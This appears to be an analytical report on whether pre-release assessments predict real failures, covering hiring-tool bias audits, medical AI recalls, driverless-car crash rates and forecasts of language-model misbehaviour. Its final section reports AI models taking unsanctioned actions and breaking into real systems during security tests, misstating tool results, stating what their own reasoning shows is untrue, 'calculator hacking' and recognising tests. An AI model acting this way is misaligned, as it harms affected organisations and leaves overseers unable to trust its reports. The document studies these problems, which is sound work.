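No one appears to have compared hiring outcomes in New York before and after the law. A study would need records of who applied and who advanced from before and after July 2023, and ideally the same records from a city without such a law. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or just made it harder to monitor, because of the discretion employers have.

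The audits can't show whether auditing changes the tools, even though employers are supposed to repeat the audits every year. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 and could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, and others mixed old and new data. Few gave enough detail to tell whether the vendor had changed the tool in between. If a ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, a reader couldn't tell whether the tool had improved or the auditor had used data from different applicants.

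*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a baseline. It uses data on about 4.2 million job applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The data stop before enforcement began, so they can't be used to measure the law's effect, but they do show how well an aggregate audit reflects what happens to applicants. Pymetrics had applicants play online games and then recommended some of them to the employer. Across all positions, it recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, the group with the highest rate. The ratio is 0.90, which is above four-fifths (0.80).

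The researchers then calculated the ratio for each position separately, which is how US guidelines define adverse impact. Of the positions with enough data, 10.62% had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates went to such positions. Only 40% of applicants stated their race, so the exact figures are uncertain.

In an interview for a trade magazine article, Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Bana explained that an average can hide this because a tool might favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white candidates apply for each kind of job. The tool advances 70 Black and 50 white candidates for warehouse jobs, and 30 Black and 50 white candidates for finance jobs. Overall, it advances half of each group, so the ratio of the Black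 selection rate to the white selection rate is 1. For finance jobs alone, the ratio is 0.6.

Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before release. Outside researchers, in a study that pymetrics funded, had inspected seven models and confirmed that the company built them to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues don't say that those seven were among the models with disparities. Still, a check on how the company builds its models and a check on its overall averages had both come out well, even though the position-by-position records contained disparities.

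*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found the same weakness. Women made up 51.5% of registrants and 49.8% of hires, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the researchers found five disparities when they examined each stage of the process, including a ratio of 0.786 at the shortlisting stage for jobs with mid-range salaries. They argue that the system would have passed an audit of the kind New York requires. The comparison is slightly inexact, because a New York audit examines the tool's selections rather than final hires, but in either case a single figure for the whole process can hide a disparity at one stage.

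New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires the city's technology department to study how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. The law sets no deadline for finishing the study and doesn't require a comparison with the years before Local Law 144.

### The audits that Europe requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives companies less discretion over whether an audit rule applies to them. The European Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as "very large", and each must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, such as assessing the risks from its recommendation algorithms. The company must then publish the audit report and explain what it has done about the auditor's recommendations. The first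 reports appeared in late 2024.

These documents could show that a platform changed a procedure because an auditor told it to. No published study appears to have tested whether such changes reduced harm to users. Such a study would be difficult because the Commission can also investigate and fine the same platforms, and the act gives them several other new duties. If harmful recommendations fell, an analyst would struggle to tell how much the audits had contributed. A comparison with platforms just below 45 million users would not isolate the effect of the audits, because those platforms are exempt from most of the other duties as well.

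## What do recalls of medical AI and crashes of driverless cars show?

Medical AI and driverless cars both have public records of failures that name the product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes recalls of individual devices, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes crash reports from each operator of driverless cars. Researchers have used these records to find that manufacturers recall medical AI less often when a clinical study supports it, and that one company's driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers do. But it is hard to tell from either result whether the assessment beforehand made any difference. Nobody has comparable findings about real failures for hiring tools or ISO/IEC 42001.

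### The 510(k) route

Most medical devices that the FDA reviews reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), after the section of the law that created it. The manufacturer has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. For example, the manufacturer of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might name an earlier program with the same purpose and show that the new one does about as well on a stored set of scans. The manufacturer doesn't usually have to try the new device on patients first. The reasoning is that a device that closely resembles an acceptably safe predicate should be safe too.

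Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024 and found that 877 of them (97.1%) came through 510(k). Another 22 used the de novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market, and two went through full premarket approval. Equivalence to an existing device has some obvious weaknesses as evidence of safety. The rules let a manufacturer claim equivalence to a device that its maker has recalled. An AI program may also do worse in a hospital whose patients or scanners differ from those in its training data, and its resemblance to an older program wouldn't reveal this.

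Many manufacturers run a clinical study anyway. In the FDA's public documents, Windecker and colleagues found a clinical study reported for 505 of the devices, a statement that there was none for 218, and no information either way for 180. Only 12 of the 505 were randomised trials, and 41 were other prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time. Another 193 were retrospective, meaning researchers ran the device on data from past patients. The documents didn't give the design of the remaining 259.

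### Recalls with and without a clinical study

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events.

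Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general. AI devices are newer, which may explain part of the difference, since a device on sale for only a year can't have had a late recall. But recalls still seem to be concentrated early. After adjusting for how long each device had been on sale, Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of devices had a recall in the first year and another 3.1% over the next two years combined.

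The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without clinical validation as for devices with it. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.6 to 4.7. Lee and colleagues counted both prospective trials and tests on past patients' data as clinical validation. They adjusted for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty, but not for whether the device included hardware.

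*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used Windecker and colleagues' list of 903 devices. Before adjustment, devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one. The table also shows the size of the difference between software and hardware.

| Group | Devices | With a recall | Share |
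|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Documents don't say | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

Ren and colleagues' study does not independently confirm Lee's. Both samples were taken from the same FDA list less than three months apart, so most of the devices must be the same. The two teams counted different numbers of devices with recalls (43 and 60), probably because they matched recall records to devices differently.

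### Why the threefold gap shrinks

Ren and colleagues then built a statistical model that accounts for each device's other characteristics, and used it to estimate the risk of recall within a year. Their baseline device was a radiology product that combines software with hardware and comes from a North American company. Its estimated risk was 3.69% with a clinical study and 4.91% without one, so the device without a study was only about a third more likely to be recalled. The 95% intervals were very wide, at 1.15% to 12.67% with a study and 1.63% to 16.81% without.

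Hardware is probably one reason the gap shrank. A device with hardware can overheat or have a faulty battery, which software alone cannot. In the adjusted model, recalls of devices with hardware occurred at 4.45 times the rate for software alone (interval 1.92 to 10.66). If devices with hardware are also less likely to have a clinical study, then hardware is a confounder, and devices without a study will have more recalls even if the study itself makes no difference.

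Hardware could explain part of the gap in recall rates between devices with a study (2.6%) and those without (7.8%), but probably not all of it. Suppose that studies have no effect, and that the chance of recall is 12.1% with hardware and 2.1% without, based on the table. If a fifth of the devices with a study and two-fifths of those without one had hardware, the recall rates would be 4.1% and 6.1%. To produce the whole gap, about 5% of the first group and 57% of the second would need to have hardware. That seems too lopsided to be likely, but the paper's main tables don't give the actual split.

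The choice of model also affects the size of the gap. Ren and colleagues had only 43 recalls and more than 30 candidate variables, some of which were bound to look important by chance, so they used a method that pulls weak associations towards zero. This is sensible, but it is partly why the adjusted gap is smaller. They also adjusted for problems that users or manufacturers reported after release. If a poorly tested device causes more problems and its maker then recalls it, adjusting for those problems removes some of the effect that a study might have had. The true gap could therefore be larger than the adjusted one.

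The paper's main finding concerns devices whose documents didn't say whether there was a study. Their hazard ratio was 1.39, meaning they were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with a study. But the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with a slightly lower rate as well as a much higher one. Ren and colleagues treated this as evidence of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1, whereas a 95% interval entirely above 1 would require 97.5%. They don't list definitely having no study among the characteristics associated with recall.

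Lee's higher figure doesn't settle the matter because it doesn't account for hardware. Ren's model leaves out whether the manufacturer was publicly traded, which was the strongest association Lee found (odds ratio 5.9). The underlying records are public, so somebody could put both variables into one model with fairly little work.

In Windecker's counts, 4 of the 53 devices with a prospective or randomised study had a recall (7.5%), compared with 1 of the 193 with a retrospective study (0.5%). If studies prevented recalls, better studies should prevent more of them, so this pattern is also a reason to doubt that clinical studies explain the gap. Prospective research is very unlikely to make devices worse. Manufacturers probably do more of it for riskier devices, and the numbers are tiny. But if the type of device can reverse the expected order here, it can also distort the comparison between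 devices with and without a study.

### What a recall measures

A recall is only a rough measure of harm. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves (Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa, 2026, *PROACTIVE-AI*), and the FDA relies heavily on companies to report problems. A company that watches its product closely may recall it over a fault that a less careful competitor would never notice. Some recalls concern faults that never hurt anyone. But a program that misses slightly too many tumours could stay on sale for years, because each doctor sees only a few of the misses. Neither Lee nor Ren counted injured patients. Lee and colleagues also note that they missed faults that companies fixed through ordinary software updates not labelled as recalls.

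Neither team knew how much hospitals used each device. Public companies made 53.2% of the devices in Lee's sample but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly. Another possible explanation is that public companies sell to more hospitals, where more people can find faults. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know how many scans or patients each device had handled.

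Reports from after release are linked to recalls much more strongly than clinical studies are, but they may not predict them. Ren and colleagues looked for each device in an American database of adverse events and in a European collection of safety notices from manufacturers. Of the 16 devices that appeared in both, 8 had a recall. However, the study recorded only whether a report existed by August 2024, so some reports may have come after the recall. A European safety notice might also describe the same fault as the American recall, in which case the notice doesn't predict the recall.

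Grasel and colleagues tried to predict recalls with a machine-learning model trained on the characteristics of about 1,300 devices. In a test set with 12 recalled devices, it found 10 and raised three false alarms. But the records of recalled and non-recalled devices came from different datasets, with 82 and 21 columns respectively, and the team used a language model to fill gaps, mostly in the records of recalled devices. The recall model may therefore have learned to recognise which dataset a record came from. A fairer test would apply it to newly cleared devices, all recorded in the same way, and check which were later recalled.

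### Waymo's crash rate

Driverless cars allow a better measurement, because a crash is closer to harm than a recall is and at least one company publishes its mileage. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) appears to be the latest comparison with human drivers in a peer-reviewed journal. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to the end of January 2025, and its benchmark is human drivers' crashes in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle.

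Waymo had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those with an injury were 96% less frequent (interval 87% to 99%), and those with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

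Waymo's researchers carried out this study, so an outside check was valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, published one in July 2026, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Driverless-car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage to NHTSA, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. To account for this difference, the researchers first read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They concluded that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of the crashes.

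According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Human drivers would have had about 200 over that distance. If crashes occur at random, a count of 64 is compatible with a true average of 49 to 82, so chance can't explain the difference.

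Waymo also publishes its own running comparison, which had reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | About 50 million | Police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Crashes with an injury | 81% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with an injury | 82% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% lower |

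The size of Waymo's apparent advantage depends partly on which human drivers it is compared with. IIHS found that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different outcomes and years, and Waymo also adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of the city where its cars drive most, some of which are more dangerous than average.

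Empty cars also complicate injury comparisons, because a driverless taxi on its way to collect a passenger has no one inside to be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has a driver. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52.1% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among crashes serious enough to compare, 28.1% of the driverless ones caused an injury, against 65.6% of the human ones. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the share rose to 43.8%, which closed about 42% of the gap. This correction is imperfect because occupied cars may drive different routes at different times, but it suggests that injury figures make driverless cars look somewhat safer than they are. Empty cars can hardly explain the whole advantage, though, because Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

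### What came before the miles

Waymo itself does the main assessment of its cars before deployment. *Waymo's safety methodologies and safety readiness determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues) describes how the company decided that its cars were ready in 2020, the year it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix. Waymo published its method for building a safety case in 2023. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) gives the company's later guidelines for approving a deployment. In a summary of its twelve criteria, Waymo (2025) explains that it has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptably low, and acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how to do this.

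In California, Waymo also needed permits. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first allowed driverless testing and deployment in April 2018, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The California Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger services. In a filing to the commission, Waymo (2024) lists four approvals it received between July 2019 and August 2023 to carry passengers, first with a human driver and later without one. The California permits did not apply to the miles driven in Phoenix or Austin.

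The outside audits came last. In December 2024, Waymo (2024) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had reviewed its programme for working with police and firefighters. TÜV SÜD then audited the safety case programme and the remote staff who advise the cars in unusual situations, and Waymo (2025) reported the results in November 2025. For the safety case programme, the auditors read policies, interviewed staff and found that the process met an industry guide and the international standard ISO 15026-2. But the data in Kusano's study ended in January 2025 and the IIHS data ended in 2024, so the safety case audit can't have contributed to the low crash rates in either.

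Waymo's internal assessment came first, and it may well have helped. But the crash record can't show whether the assessment repeatedly kept dangerous versions of the software off the road, or whether the engineers built a good driver and the assessment approved everything they submitted. To find out, a researcher would need to know which versions Waymo rejected and how they would have performed. Rejected versions don't carry passengers, so someone would have to estimate their crash rates in simulation or on a test track. It would also help to compare the crash rate Waymo predicted before each release with the rate that followed.

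Waymo's low crash rate counts slightly in favour of its assessment, because a high rate would have counted against it. But researchers have nothing to compare, because the data cover a single company that passed its own assessment. Waymo describes its crash data as "retrospective validation" of performance on the road, and says it evaluates readiness through the safety case.

California's new rules, which the DMV adopted in April 2026, give outsiders more to examine. Applicants must submit a structured safety case, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, and complete at least 50,000 miles in each phase of testing for light vehicles. The law firm Covington (2026) puts the total required before driverless commercial deployment at 100,000 miles.

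That distance is far too short to establish a crash rate. The IIHS figures imply that human drivers have about four police-reportable crashes per million miles. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would therefore average 0.4 crashes in 100,000 miles, and about two-thirds of such cars would have none. A car five times as dangerous would average two crashes, but would still have about a 14% chance of having none. In the first phase, a safety driver on board can also prevent crashes. The required miles may reveal a very unsafe system, but the safety case has to provide most of the evidence.

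Tests can be designed to find bad systems more quickly. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed only 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested, and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. To find out whether this test predicts crashes on public roads, researchers would have to apply it to several commercial systems and compare the scores with each system's later crash rate.

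### Cruise's permit

Cruise, the driverless-car company that General Motors owned, also held permits from the California DMV. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had hit her and fled, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023). InsideEVs reported that the DMV had asked Cruise to halve its fleet after an earlier crash with a fire truck.

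On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, though the company could still test with a safety driver. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds, including that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED reported that the company had failed to disclose full details of the collision.

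The DMV had therefore given permits to both Waymo and Cruise, whose cars it later judged unsafe. A passenger could not have told the two companies apart by whether they had a permit. The permits may still have kept worse companies off the road, and the DMV could suspend them in response to what happened after deployment. The suspension stopped Cruise's driverless crashes in California while it lasted, because the cars stopped driving without a human. It made the streets safer only if those cars had been crashing more often than the human drivers who replaced them.

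Nobody outside Cruise can calculate its crash rate from the public records, because the company didn't publish the necessary mileage. IIHS attributed 50 police-reportable crashes to Cruise between 2021 and 2024, including any under human supervision. Human drivers average about four crashes per million miles, so 50 crashes would match the human average over 12.5 million miles but be twice the average over 6.25 million. The human rate in San Francisco may also differ from this overall average.

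Jang partly got around the missing mileage by comparing how often cars strike and are struck in rear-end crashes. Human drivers as a group hit another car from behind as often as another car hits them, so their ratio is 1. For driverless cars in the more serious crashes, the ratio was 0.121, meaning they struck another car about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. The method uses the number of times a car is struck as a stand-in for how much it drives, so it would mislead if driverless cars braked so abruptly that others hit them more often. That doesn't seem to be true of Waymo, since Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended its cars 40% less often per mile than human-driven ones. With Waymo excluded, Jang's ratio was 0.143, with an interval from 0 to 0.45. The other companies' cars also seem to have been good at avoiding the vehicle ahead, but this figure combines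 Cruise with its competitors and leaves out collisions with pedestrians.

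## Do tests before release predict how AI models fail in use?

For fairly common kinds of misbehaviour, tests before release can predict the rate in use reasonably well. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 different ways, then measured how often it did so in ChatGPT. Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the measured rate. But overall the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming the new model would behave like the old one. The method also can't predict the rare, severe failures that worry people most.

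Developers test general-purpose models in several ways. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that produces a score. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or other models try to provoke harmful behaviour. AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, relies on such tests. An alignment assessment is a check for signs that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, for example by deceiving users. In a risk report, a company combines such results with facts about its safeguards to argue how likely its models are to cause serious harm.

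To check whether any of these predicts failures, a developer has to write down an expected failure rate before release and then measure the rate in comparable use, with the same definition of failure. Most test results aren't forecasts of this kind, because testers deliberately choose unusual conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). The institute had given the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. The test exposed a serious fault, but the 21% rate is not an estimate of how often the same thing will happen in customers' sessions.

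Good test results are also hard to interpret. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the benchmarks.

### Zero failures in 3,000 tests

Suppose a developer tries 3,000 typical requests and never sees a certain behaviour. If the behaviour's true rate is *p*, the chance of not seeing it in 3,000 requests is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% if the rate is 0.1%, and smaller if the rate is higher. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. More generally, after *n* tests without a failure, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

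A rate of 0.1% means at most 1,000 occurrences in a million uses, if that rate is the upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 uses, or about 100 times in a million, has a 74% chance of not appearing in any of the 3,000 tests. The developer would need 300,000 tests in which the behaviour never occurred to lower the limit to ten occurrences per million uses.

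The rule also holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use. The true rate is probably lower than the bound if the test requests are more provocative than real ones, but it could be higher if customers use the model in ways the testers never thought of.

### Forecasting behaviour that no test has produced

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information out of each test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt might lead to a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. Even if 100,000 prompts each have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

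The method extrapolates from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test set to a larger number of prompts. If the highest probability is written as 10 to the power −*k*, the method relies on *k* tending to shrink by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| Number of prompts | *k* for the riskiest prompt | Its chance of producing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 4 | 0.01% |
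| 1,000 (tested) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |

In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues tried to get Claude models to give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested 100 to 1,000 prompts at a time and forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more.

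These experiments measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computing power to calculate but is often tiny. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5.

Researchers also forecast whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, depending on the instructions a business had given it. The average error was 5 percentage points overall, but 14 points on the questions where forecasting mattered most because no instructions in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than the alternative. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it does in an open-ended task.

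The main weakness is that none of these "deployments" involved real users. A language model wrote all the prompts, and the researchers divided them into a small test set and a large deployment set. The study therefore shows that a forecast based on a few prompts can hold for many prompts of the same kind. In real use, the kinds of prompts also change, because people find new uses for a model and attackers adapt to its defences.

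### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues instead took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2, and cut each one off after a user message. GPT-5.4 then wrote the next reply. A third model graded the replies for each of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies that showed each kind was its forecast rate. After release, the same grader graded GPT-5.4's replies in about 700,000 real conversations from two weeks in March 2026. The table shows six of the 20 results, per 100,000 replies.

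| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating things its own reasoning indicates are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

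The method did best on false claims about tools (first row), which more than tripled between the two models. The forecast predicted almost all of that increase. The method did worst on calculator hacking (last row), in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The researchers expected this to become rarer, but it became three times as common. All five forecasts that missed by more than a factor of two were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error for a safety test.

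A forecast also has to be more accurate than the guess that nothing will change, which takes no effort to make. That guess was within a factor of two for 13 of the 20 behaviours, compared with 15 for the forecasts. On the statistical score that the researchers had chosen in advance, the forecasts were no better on average (p = 0.66). They were closer to the truth for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This favours the method, because a developer mostly needs a forecast when something is about to change, but the developer doesn't know beforehand which behaviours will change.

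Conventional adversarial tests did worse. OpenAI keeps a collection of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and Williams and colleagues checked whether scores on it moved in the same direction as the rates in use. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The difficult prompts gave the right direction in 7 of these cases, and the simulated conversations did in 12. Three of the difficult prompts' six failures concerned extremist content. The prompts had produced none from any of the models, so they couldn't register changes in the real rate, which moved between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

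OpenAI nearly met the standard of recording a forecast before release. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the method and registered new forecasts, which are the ones in the table, on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts were closer than the no-change guess for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but they were not statistically significantly better than the difficult prompts (p = 0.13).

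The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, and less from changes in what users were asking. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the ChatGPT environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they suspect was the main fault, so later forecasts may be better.

The same grader produced both the forecasts and the measurements, so if it misses a subtle kind of deception, the two numbers can agree and both be wrong. The study left out business customers, the interface for software developers and the coding product Codex. It also counted bad replies without measuring the harm they caused, which can vary widely. For example, a false claim about a search might have no effect on one user but lead another to lose a job.

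For the typical behaviour, the rate also varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, perhaps because OpenAI kept updating the model's standing instructions. This fits Brundage and colleagues' warning that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

An independent auditor could use a weaker version of the method to make a rough forecast without the company's private data. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and in 64% of cases the results correctly predicted which of two models would do better. OpenAI notes on its alignment blog that chats from people who agreed to share them may not represent more sensitive uses.

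### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and the measured failure rate will then be wrong for ordinary use. Conventional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

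A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. But in a set of tests for scheming, 26.8% of the model's written reasoning samples mentioned that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in real use. Simulated conversations avoid most of this problem because they are real conversations up to the last reply.

People usually worry that models behave better when they think someone is testing them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the UK institute's scenario, and that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The reason could be improved training or recognition of the test. The test scores alone fit both explanations, which predict very different behaviour in use.

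Models might also behave worse in a test if they believe nobody can get hurt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The search covered tests and training, and in most of those transcripts the model probably had no way to reach a real system, so dividing four by 481 million wouldn't give a failure rate for ordinary use.

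### A correct verdict on weak evidence

Catastrophic failures have no measurable rate, so companies argue from indirect evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with a chain of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

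The evaluator METR published a review in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. Their main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They didn't think Anthropic's report was enough to rule out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

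The company's verdict of low risk may well be correct, but a method that can't detect high risk would have produced the same verdict either way. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the company's method returns "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. The report should then lower the reader's estimate only to 8.6%. If the method returned "low" just 5% of the time when the risk was high, the same report should lower the estimate to 0.6%. A year without a catastrophe wouldn't show which kind of method the company had used, because such a year is likely in both cases.

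The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which is less than even the lowest AI Assurance Level calls for. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR says that the company removed nothing and that no conclusion changed.

The argument that risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited also stops holding as models improve. METR had relied partly on this argument a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but by June 2026 the argument was getting harder to make. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and couldn't determine an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's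 Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from automated research was low as of July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Parts of a risk report could still be checked against outcomes. A rating of "low" has no number attached, but a company could forecast how often its monitoring will catch planted attempts at sabotage, or how many unauthorised actions its staff will find in the next six months. The results would be known within a year. A company whose forecasts were repeatedly right would give readers more reason to trust its judgement about events that nobody can count.

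### Whether the fixes reduce incidents

The best argument for testing before release is that tests find faults and developers fix them. Brundage and colleagues reported that government testers have found such faults. OpenAI says that its simulations have exposed blind spots in its other tests and informed its safeguards and deployment decisions. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. A test can be useful in this way even if it predicts failure rates badly.

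Williams and colleagues didn't measure how many incidents the fixes prevent. They may not prevent many, since OpenAI was already tracking calculator hacking when it released GPT-5.4, and the rate still tripled.

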